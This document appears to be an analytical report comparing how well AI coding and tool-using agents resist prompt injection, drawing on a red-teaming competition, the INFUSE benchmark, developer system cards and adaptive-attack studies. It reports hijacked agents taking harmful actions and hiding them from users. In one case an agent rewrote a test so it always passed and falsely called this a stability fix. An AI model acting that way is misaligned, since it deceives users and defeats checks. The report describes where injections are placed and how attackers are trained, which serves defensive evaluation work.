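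Each scenario begins in the middle of a conversation. The user has already asked for something, and the material the agent is about to process has a gap for the contestant's text. The contestant can read the whole conversation and knows which harmful action they must get the agent to take. The agent then continues for one turn, which can include several tool calls, and the contestant sees the response.

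For the coding scenarios, the designers copied real open-source projects and took the earlier part of the conversation from real sessions with coding tools. They put the gaps for injected text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as code comments, configuration files and pull request descriptions. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to contribute to a database package. A successful injection in the project's documentation led the agent to rewrite a test so that it always passed and to tell the user that this made the test more stable.

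The harmful actions were all related to the work in progress, so the attacks were closer to task-aligned injections than AgentDojo's were. The concealment requirement applied in full to 32 scenarios. In seven others only the harmful action counted, and in two only the final message did.

### Results by model and setting

Contestants found successful attacks against every model. The attack success rate over all attempts ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The GPT models were among the more resistant, and Kimi K2's rate was 4.8 percent.

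For most scenarios, the ASR is the share of attempts in which the agent took the harmful action, multiplied by the share of those in which it also hid what it had done. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16 percent of attempts and hid it in about 53 percent of those, which gives 8.5 percent. Dividing the ASR by the second share gives an approximate action rate for the Claude models:

| Model | ASR | Harmful actions that the agent hid | Attempts with a harmful action |
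|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | about 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | about 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | about 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | about 53% | about 16% |

Opus 4.5 took the harmful action about two-thirds as often as Haiku 4.5 and was a little over half as likely to hide it. Part of Opus 4.5's lead therefore comes from telling the user about the action more often.

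Attacks succeeded least often against coding agents, at 2.51 percent, compared with 3.13 percent for agents operating a computer and 4.82 percent for agents with other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios look more like developers' safety training material because they were based on real sessions. If so, the lower rate reflects training on familiar situations, and unfamiliar coding tasks could be riskier. But the harmful actions also differed between settings, and some may have been harder to bring about.

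The published 95 percent interval for coding, 2.41 to 2.62 percent, is too narrow because it was calculated as if every attempt were independent. About 50 people accounted for 88 percent of the activity, and there were only 15 coding scenarios. A different set of 15 scenarios could easily have given a rate outside that range.

A model's overall attack success rate can also be a poor measure of its safety in coding. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall rate was 8.5 percent, in large part because 16.2 percent of computer-use attacks succeeded.

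### Capability and resistance

Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's ASR with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so models with higher scores tended to be slightly harder to hijack. With so few models, however, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 30 percent of the time (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85 percent, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

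In AgentDojo's 2024 results, by contrast, more capable models had clearly higher attack success rates. The Arena used different models and attacks, so the two results don't show that the relationship has reversed. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that more capable models were not consistently more resistant.

Within the Claude 4.5 family, the larger models did better, but all three models belong to one generation. The differences between them are also not purely an effect of size, because Haiku 4.5 ran with thinking enabled (it could reason before responding) and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did not.

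The competition's results don't allow a fair comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 was included only in the second of the two main rounds, so it faced fewer scenarios and fewer attack attempts.

### Replaying successful attacks

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They replayed these attacks against all 13 models and two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without thinking. They used only 2,449 of the attacks on models that can't process images.

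An attack that had beaten a resistant model usually worked widely, while one that had beaten a vulnerable model rarely worked on a resistant one:

| Model the attacks had beaten | Number of attacks | ASR when replayed on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% on Opus 4.5, over 10% on all others |
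| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Dziemian and colleagues think attacks strong enough to overcome safety training exploit basic weaknesses in how many models follow instructions. Selection could produce much the same pattern. Only strong attacks can beat Opus 4.5, but weak ones can also beat Qwen3 VL, so the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL include many weak ones.

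There is some direct evidence that models share weaknesses. With small changes, one attack template that presented the conversation as a simulation worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) warns that an attacker who develops an attack on the best available model can probably hijack the others too. This pattern also makes progress harder to measure. Attacks that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 VL and Amazon's two Nova models made up 45 percent of the replayed attacks, while those that beat Opus 4.5 made up less than 2 percent. A new model could resist nearly all of this collection and still be vulnerable to attacks like the ones that beat Opus 4.5.

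The replays also provide the study's clearest comparison between model generations. Attacks succeeded 45 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent against Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is biased towards the newer model, because 344 of the attacks were included because they had already beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even if all 344 succeeded again, removing them would lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate only to about 37 percent, still more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's.

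Gemini 3 Pro was therefore much better at resisting these attacks. But in Liu and colleagues' tests of Cline and WindSurf, the later Gemini 3.1 Pro was no safer than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A single replay is also an unreliable test of any one attack. Attacks often failed when replayed against the same model they had originally worked on, although at least half of those against Claude and GPT models worked again.

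### What the Arena's percentages depend on

An ASR based on attempts depends on the attackers as well as the model. Each contestant saw the models under random names, which discouraged people from choosing targets by reputation. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. But contestants could concentrate on any model or scenario and reuse attacks that had worked elsewhere. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate, so contestants had not run out of ways to attack even the most resistant models.

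OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models. On a copy of the Arena, it found successful attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human attackers. OpenAI used a very large amount of computing power to train GPT-Red, and outsiders don't have access to the model. Still, the result shows that a low success rate for human contestants may mean only that good attacks are hard for people to find.

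Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since real attackers usually can't read the user's conversation or see which tools the agent has called. That bound can apply only to attackers about as skilled as the contestants.

Ten of the 13 models ran without thinking. In the replays, 35 percent of attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 without thinking and 30 percent with it, so the setting may matter, but one model isn't enough to tell how much. The organisers also asked developers to switch off separate filters, so the results describe the models better than the products people use.

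### A later round with newer models

Gray Swan planned quarterly rounds to keep the test current. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a benchmark from the first quarter of 2026, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that worked on several models. It measures the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

| Older model | Newer model | Older model's rate | Newer model's rate |
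|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.8% | 20.0% |

Anthropic's model improved, while OpenAI's hardly changed. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards. That difference would tend to make the other developers' models look safer, so it can't explain Claude's lead. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on this benchmark.

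These rates combine coding with computer use and other tools, so they don't show how much either series improved in software repair. The attacks also predate the newest models and weren't adapted to them.

### INFUSE

INFUSE tests every model with the same prepared attacks. This avoids the uneven effort of a competition, but nobody adapts the attacks to each target. The agents run in Mini-SWE-Agent and work on 40 tasks, from fixing bugs to organising files, by issuing shell commands in an isolated container. The attacks appear in file contents and names, configuration files, terminal output and archives, and try, for example, to leak credentials, give the attacker access to the machine or install a malicious package.

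Not every attack fits every task, and the experiment without defences produced 26,220 attacked runs. GPT-4o mini read the record of each run and judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions, while a program checked for concrete results, such as a changed file. The average attack success rate was 19.6 percent according to the judge and 15.4 percent according to the program. These rates are not comparable with the Arena's, because neither measure requires the agent to hide anything.

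Nguyen and colleagues conclude that newer or more capable models are not consistently more robust. Their main example is GPT-5, which had an attack success rate of 26.3 percent, compared with 12.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8.4 percent for GPT-5-Nano. But GPT-5-Nano is from the same generation as GPT-5, and GPT-5.4, the only newer model in the example, was more robust than GPT-5.

Better evidence that newer models can be worse comes from other pairs in the same results. Some pairs in this table skip releases in between:

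| Older model | Newer model | ASR according to the judge | ASR according to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | 16.8% → 33.8% | 7.5% → 27.1% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | 26.3% → 12.6% | 25.8% → 19.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.5% → 8.4% | 9.8% → 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 17.6% → 41.9% | 15.3% → 36.2% |

The two large increases in ASR came with large gains in ordinary task completion. Without an attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo completed 17.5 percent of tasks and GPT-4o mini completed 77.5 percent. For the two Flash-Lite models, the figures were 67.5 and 92.5 percent. This fits the earlier argument that greater skill also helps the attacker. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 both completed 92.5 percent, so lower ability can't easily explain GPT-5.4's lower ASR.

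Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as a necessary part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's request. It completed the user's task in 94.3 percent of attacked runs, so a failed task would rarely have alerted the user.

The size of GPT-5.4's improvement is uncertain because the ASR fell by about half according to the judge but only by about a quarter according to the program. People labelled a sample of runs and found that the judge had missed 24 of the 60 in which the agent followed the injection. The program also makes mistakes, because an agent can produce a suspicious-looking result during ordinary work. The Flash-Lite and Haiku comparisons have a further weakness because the models in each pair completed different numbers of runs and may not have faced the same mix of attacks.

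Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate according to the judge, at 3.2 percent, but a spending limit had cut its runs short. The program found the attacker's intended result in 11.4 percent of those runs. Nguyen and colleagues warn against interpreting the 3.2 percent figure as resistance.

### Bug fixing in INFUSE

Ten of the 40 tasks are bug fixes, the closest match to SWE-bench. Their average ASR, according to the judge, was 9.7 percent, compared with 20.3 percent for the other 30. Other tasks also resemble parts of a developer's job, and some were much riskier:

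| Task | ASR |
|---|---|
| Replacing insecure cryptography | 49.1% |
| Setting up dependencies | 47.9% |
| Configuring automated builds and tests | 26.1% |
| Writing unit tests (two tasks) | 22.4% and 12.4% |
| Fixing bugs (average of ten tasks) | 9.7% |

The Arena also found that attacks succeeded less often in coding than in other work, but neither result means that bug fixing is inherently safe. Many of INFUSE's attacks try to make the agent do something that has little to do with a bug, such as create an administrator account. An extra configuration step may seem less suspicious when the agent is already installing software. Injections that looked like advice about the fix, such as FCV-Attack's requests for extra logging, often succeeded during bug fixing.

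These averages combine all the models, so they don't show whether GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5 when fixing bugs.

### The same attacks in Claude Code and Codex

Nguyen and colleagues also replayed 456 successful attacks with the same model and task but in a different scaffold, either Claude Code or the command-line version of Codex. Only 102 (22.4 percent) worked again. Eight of 50 worked on GPT-5.4 in Codex, and seven of 25 worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code.

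Some of this drop would probably have occurred even if the scaffold had stayed the same. The replays included only attacks that had already worked once, and the Arena's reruns show that such attacks often fail the second time. A fair comparison would also replay them in Mini-SWE-Agent and include the attacks that had failed there. GPT-4o mini's lower rate may partly reflect poor performance, since it completed only 20.5 percent of tasks in Claude Code and 13.6 percent in Codex.

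Changing the instructions in the scaffold lowered the average ASR for five models from 58.2 to 14.3 percent on a selection of especially vulnerable tasks. The changed prompt put the user's request in brackets and told the agent to ignore instructions from anywhere else, and the scaffold repeated this after every tool output. Peng and colleagues' general request to write secure code had much less effect, perhaps because it didn't specify whose instructions to follow.

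In software repair, this defence has the same difficulty as SecPO, because the agent has to follow directions in a bug report written by a stranger. Putting the report inside the brackets would also put any injection it contains there.

Training the model also helped against INFUSE's fixed attacks, which succeeded 29.6 percent of the time against a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 7.8 percent of the time against its Meta-SecAlign version. But Arena contestants, who could adapt their attacks, also targeted a 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model. The replay collection includes 217 successful attacks against it, more than against any Claude or GPT model, even though it couldn't be tested in the computer-use scenarios.

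## What developers report from one release to the next

The Arena and INFUSE each tested a set of models at one point in time. Developers test every major release and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards allow the longest comparison because they list injection results separately for coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks and prompt injection together in about a page.

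Anthropic's coding results run from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Fable 5.2 followed in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse so that anyone can use it.

The attacks changed several times during this period, so a lower or higher figure in a later card doesn't necessarily mean that the newer model is safer or worse.

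### Coding results from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5

For coding, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, the company that ran the Arena. Shade combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human attackers, and it gets 200 attempts at each scenario. These results are for models with thinking enabled and no additional safeguards:

| Attacker | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
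|---|---|---|---|
| First version of Shade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.3% | 70.0% |
| First version of Shade | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.3% | 10.0% |
| First version of Shade | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Second version of Shade | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.71% | 90.0% |
| Second version of Shade | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Second version of Shade | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.34% | 60.0% |
| Second version of Shade | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 57.5% |
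| Second version of Shade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 17.5% |
| Second version of Shade | Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 20.0% |
| Second version of Shade | Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 32.5% |

The first three rows come from Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. By May, Shade could no longer find successful attacks on the latest models, so Gray Swan trained a stronger version against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older models. Anthropic warns in the Opus 4.8 card against comparing the new results with earlier ones, so Opus 4.7 could be safer than Opus 4.6 even though its figure is higher.

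Comparisons within each version of Shade are more informative, and they don't show steady progress. The share of attempts that succeeded tripled from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, although the number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt hardly changed (24 and 23 of 40). Gray Swan had not trained the attacker on either model, so the comparison is reasonably fair. The share of successful attempts then fell by more than 90% with Opus 5.

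Anthropic defends Opus 4.8 as a better compromise between resisting attacks and avoiding false alarms, saying it mistakes harmless content for an injection less often than Opus 4.7 does. If so, some of what made Opus 4.7 resistant also interfered with useful work.

The Mythos models also became slightly easier to attack. Shade never succeeded against Mythos Preview, but it succeeded at least once against Mythos 5 in eight of 40 scenarios. If the two models were equally vulnerable, all eight would fall on the newer one by chance in fewer than one in 300 experiments. Still, fewer than one in 200 attempts on Mythos 5 succeeded.

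Sonnet improved most, with successful attacks falling from 12.71 percent of attempts against Sonnet 4.6 to 0.31 percent against Sonnet 5. But Gray Swan had trained the attacker on Sonnet 4.6 and not on Sonnet 5, which exaggerates the difference.

Whether thinking is turned on can matter more than the model version. Turning it off raised the share of successful injection attempts from 2.34 to 10.43 percent for Opus 4.7 and from 12.71 to 45.26 percent for Sonnet 4.6. If a test compared an older model without thinking to a newer one with it, readers could easily mistake the effect of the setting for progress between versions.

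Anthropic doesn't describe the tasks or the attacker's goals in the 40 scenarios, so it isn't clear how many involve fixing bugs or whether the attacker ever asks for an insecure patch of the kind FCV-Attack produces.

### Zero percent in coding and 78.6 percent in a graphical interface

VentureBeat contrasted Opus 4.6's results in coding, where no attacks succeeded, with its results in a graphical interface, where 17.8 percent of single attempts succeeded and the rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt.

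These figures match the Opus 4.6 card, but Anthropic used different attackers in the two settings. VentureBeat wrongly describes the second result as what happens when someone moves "that same attack" to a graphical interface. Opus 4.5 with thinking had stopped every attack by the original attacker for graphical interfaces, so Gray Swan supplied a stronger one. The original attacker also never succeeded against Opus 4.6 with thinking. The difference between the two results therefore depends heavily on the stronger attacker, not only on the interface.

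The coding result of zero successful attacks also covers more attempts than VentureBeat's summary suggests, because Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario. The other models' percentages in the same test are consistent with 40 scenarios, which would mean 8,000 attempts. Attempts on the same scenario aren't independent, so counting scenarios is safer. Zero successes in 40 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9 percent of scenarios.

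In the graphical interface, the chance of at least one success rises from 17.8 percent after one attempt to 78.6 percent after 200. If the attempts were independent, it would pass 78.6 percent after eight attempts and 99 percent after 25.

The difference comes from variation among the scenarios. Later cards report 14 scenarios, so 78.6 percent corresponds to 11 of them. In those 11, the attacker succeeded in about 23 percent of attempts on average. In the other three, it failed all 200 times. More attempts of the same kind would probably have achieved little there, but a different kind of attack might have succeeded.

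Coding follows the same pattern. If each attempt independently had a 0.3 percent chance of success, Opus 4.5's rate, then 200 attempts would produce at least one success 45 percent of the time. Shade succeeded in only 10 percent of scenarios. A model's average rate can therefore be very low while a few tasks remain easy to attack.

### The longest series with the same attacker

Anthropic said in February that it would use the stronger attacker for graphical interfaces in all future reports. Later publications repeat some of the same figures, which indicates that it did. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the Mythos Preview results, lists Opus 4.6 at the same 17.8 percent, and the Opus 4.8 card repeats that summary's figures for Mythos Preview and Sonnet 4.6. These tests therefore allow a comparison of five successive Opus releases, again with thinking and without additional safeguards:

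| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.0% | 11 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 11 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.46% | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |

Opus 5 is clearly harder to hijack in these scenarios than Opus 4.5 was eight months earlier. But most of the improvement came with one release, Opus 4.7, and Opus 4.8 lost part of it.

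Opus 4.8 also did worse than Opus 4.7 on Agent Red Teaming (ART), a benchmark for agents with other tools that replays attacks from an earlier Gray Swan competition in 19 scenarios. With thinking turned off, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts was 16.5 percent for Opus 4.5, 14.8 percent for Opus 4.6, 4.8 percent for Opus 4.7 and 14.4 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic stopped reporting ART results after Opus 4.8 because its models resisted nearly all the attacks.

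The ART figure for Opus 4.5 is much lower than the 63 percent that The Decoder reported for the same model and number of attempts. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 has one chart for indirect injections alone and another that also covers jailbreaks and attacks by the user. The Decoder's figure probably comes from the second chart. Gray Swan also corrected its grading between the two cards.

### What a stronger attacker does to low rates

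An unchanged test is the best way to compare releases, but it gradually becomes easier for newer models. In every card from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.1, Anthropic warns that fixed attacks can give a false sense of security. It cites *The Attacker Moves Second* by Nasr and colleagues (2025), which shows that stronger adaptive attacks can bypass defences against jailbreaks and injections.

The recent Shade tests are only partly adaptive, because Gray Swan trains the attacker against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged on the newest ones. A new release therefore has an advantage over its predecessors until Gray Swan retrains the attacker.

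The card for Fable 5.1 shows how large this advantage can be. Gray Swan trained a third version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic reports these shares of successful attempts, with thinking enabled:

| Model | Second version of Shade | Third version of Shade | Third version, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
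| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

Probes are detectors that inspect the output of tools for injections before the model acts on it.

The new attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68 to 90.93 percent with no change in the model or the scenarios, so the lower figure was a poor guide to what a better attacker could do. Two months earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 5 as its most robust Opus model for coding. That may still be true, since nobody has published results for older Opus models against the new attacker.

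The ranking also changed. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the second version but much less safe against the third. Without probes, Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate against both versions, although it belongs to a lower tier than Opus.

The third version of Shade succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios against Opus 5, with or without probes. Anthropic regards this version as a stress test rather than an estimate of real-world risk. The attacker had trained on the test scenarios, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how a user has set up the agent.

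Browser tests show a similar jump. In February, Anthropic gave its attacker ten attempts at each of 389 scenarios, and the attacker succeeded against Opus 4.6 with thinking in 2.06 percent of them. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that attacks succeeded against the same model in 80.41 percent of the 148 environments in a later test. Attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded in one of those environments.

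Mythos Preview's advantage also shrank against new attacks. Professional attackers developed another set of 129 browser environments by testing Opus 4.7, and attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded in 14 percent of them. According to Anthropic, attacks on Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, succeeded in 71 of the 129, or 55 percent, and 29.7 percent of attempts succeeded, up from 5.9 percent against Mythos Preview.

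### Do newer models keep their lead?

Academic studies have also used adaptive attacks to test models that looked safe against fixed attacks. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to attack agents in AgentDojo. Most early attacks fail completely, which gives the small model nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore had another model compare each new attack with the best one so far, and rewarded the small model when the new attack looked more promising, even if neither attack had worked.

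GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5-nano, small models from successive OpenAI generations, both faced the full set of 949 test cases:

| Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Best of six fixed attacks | Learned attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 39.2% | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 80.4% | 1.6% | 11.5% |

The newer model was safer against both fixed and learned attacks. It also completed twice as many ordinary tasks, so a lack of skill can't explain its resistance. The older model was about 13 times as vulnerable as the newer one to the best fixed attack, but only about four times as vulnerable to the learned attacks.

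The attacker could make up to 260 queries per test case, so repeated attempts alone would probably have produced some of the increase. The learned attacks also succeeded in 21.9 percent of cases against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, where the fixed attacks had never succeeded.

Fixed attacks can also hide differences between models. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IterInject*, tested four recent models on a benchmark called InjecAgent. Its original attacks succeeded no more than 3.6 percent of the time against any of them. The researchers then had another model revise each attack, using a description of how the agent had responded to earlier versions:

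| Model | Original attacks | Revised attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0.0% | 33.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.0% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.6% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.2% | 90.3% |

The study also reports successful attacks on five of nine targets in Claude Code, but the agent was running MiniMax-M2.1, so the result is not evidence about Anthropic's models.

Neither study tested software repair, so they don't show how much adaptive attacks would raise the rate for task-aligned injections in a bug report.

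### When an older model answers

Another complication in the Fable results is that Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable when Anthropic's classifier for cyberattacks flags a request as risky. Anthropic first included these fallbacks in its coding tests in the Fable 5.1 card, because they are part of what users experience.

Against the second version of Shade, Opus 4.8 handled 95 percent of the valid requests sent to Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded in 9.77 percent of the requests Opus 4.8 handled and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Against the third version, Opus 4.8 handled about 64 percent of requests and accounted for every successful attack. These figures imply that roughly 89 percent of attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded. Fable 5.1 resisted all 2,826 attacks it handled.

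This is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but the classifier removed the requests that looked most like cyberattacks, and the remaining ones may have been easier to resist. Nobody tested how Fable 5.1 would have handled the requests that went to Opus 4.8, so the result also doesn't show that the fallback made Fable 5.1 less safe.

Choosing a newer model doesn't guarantee that it will do the work. A safeguard meant to stop people from using Claude for hacking exposed users to the weaknesses of an older model. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

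Fallbacks probably also explain why the rate for Opus 5 against the second version of Shade rose from 0.56 percent in July to 2.68 percent in September. Opus 4.8 handled 57 percent of the valid requests sent to Opus 5 in the September test.

Another correction affects the July figures, because Gray Swan discovered that runs of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had used thinking. The correction raised the reported rate for Opus 5 without thinking in the graphical-interface test from 0.39 to 3.57 percent.

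### Safeguards around the model

Probes often reduced successful attacks more than switching to a new model did. Against the third version of Shade, they cut the attack success rate for Opus 5 by four-fifths, to 18.21 percent, but lowered Sonnet 5's only from 19.47 to 15.76 percent. They rarely stopped every attack in a scenario. With probes on, the attacker succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without them.

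Auto mode, now the default in Claude Code, adds a second classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. An attack has to get past both the probes and this classifier. Anthropic tested the combination on the 129 browser environments in Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work:

| Model, with thinking | Successful attempts without safeguards | Successful attempts with auto mode |
|---|---|---|
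| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |

With auto mode, the differences between the models almost disappear. However, the attackers developed these attacks by testing Opus 4.7, not by trying to get past auto mode.

Anthropic recorded no successful attacks in its browser tests of Opus 5 with auto mode. But in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) reports that Johann Rehberger, an outside researcher, claims an 80 percent success rate against Opus 5 with auto mode in Claude Code. Rehberger's attack may not have made the model follow an injected instruction. If so, the attack is closer to the poisoned code in CIPR than to prompt injection, though it could harm the user just as seriously.

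### OpenAI and Google on a shared benchmark

Anthropic's cards also report other developers' results on the Gray Swan benchmark described earlier. On the version from the first quarter of 2026, attacks succeeded at nearly equal rates against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the other GPT-5.6 models were much more vulnerable. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0 percent of the time against Sol, 30.4 percent against Terra and 43.9 percent against Luna. Vulnerability therefore differed far more among the GPT-5.6 models than between GPT-5.5 and Sol.

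The September version is larger, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.0 to 4.8 percent, although the model had not changed. The new attacks may have been harder to resist, and the September test also allowed fallbacks to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, 1.0 percent, compared with 6.5 percent for Fable 5.

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust model from another developer, at 9.2 percent. Most of the others were between 24 and 53 percent. The benchmark isn't a fair comparison between Gemini generations, because contestants had attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro in the competition that supplied the first set of attacks. For the September version, Anthropic left out every model that contestants had attacked.

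The benchmark measures serious, irreversible harm, such as stealing or destroying data. Its low rates for coding depend on the attacks it contains. In coding, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts only 0.3 percent of the time. In the same card, 56.87 percent of attempts by the third version of Shade succeeded.
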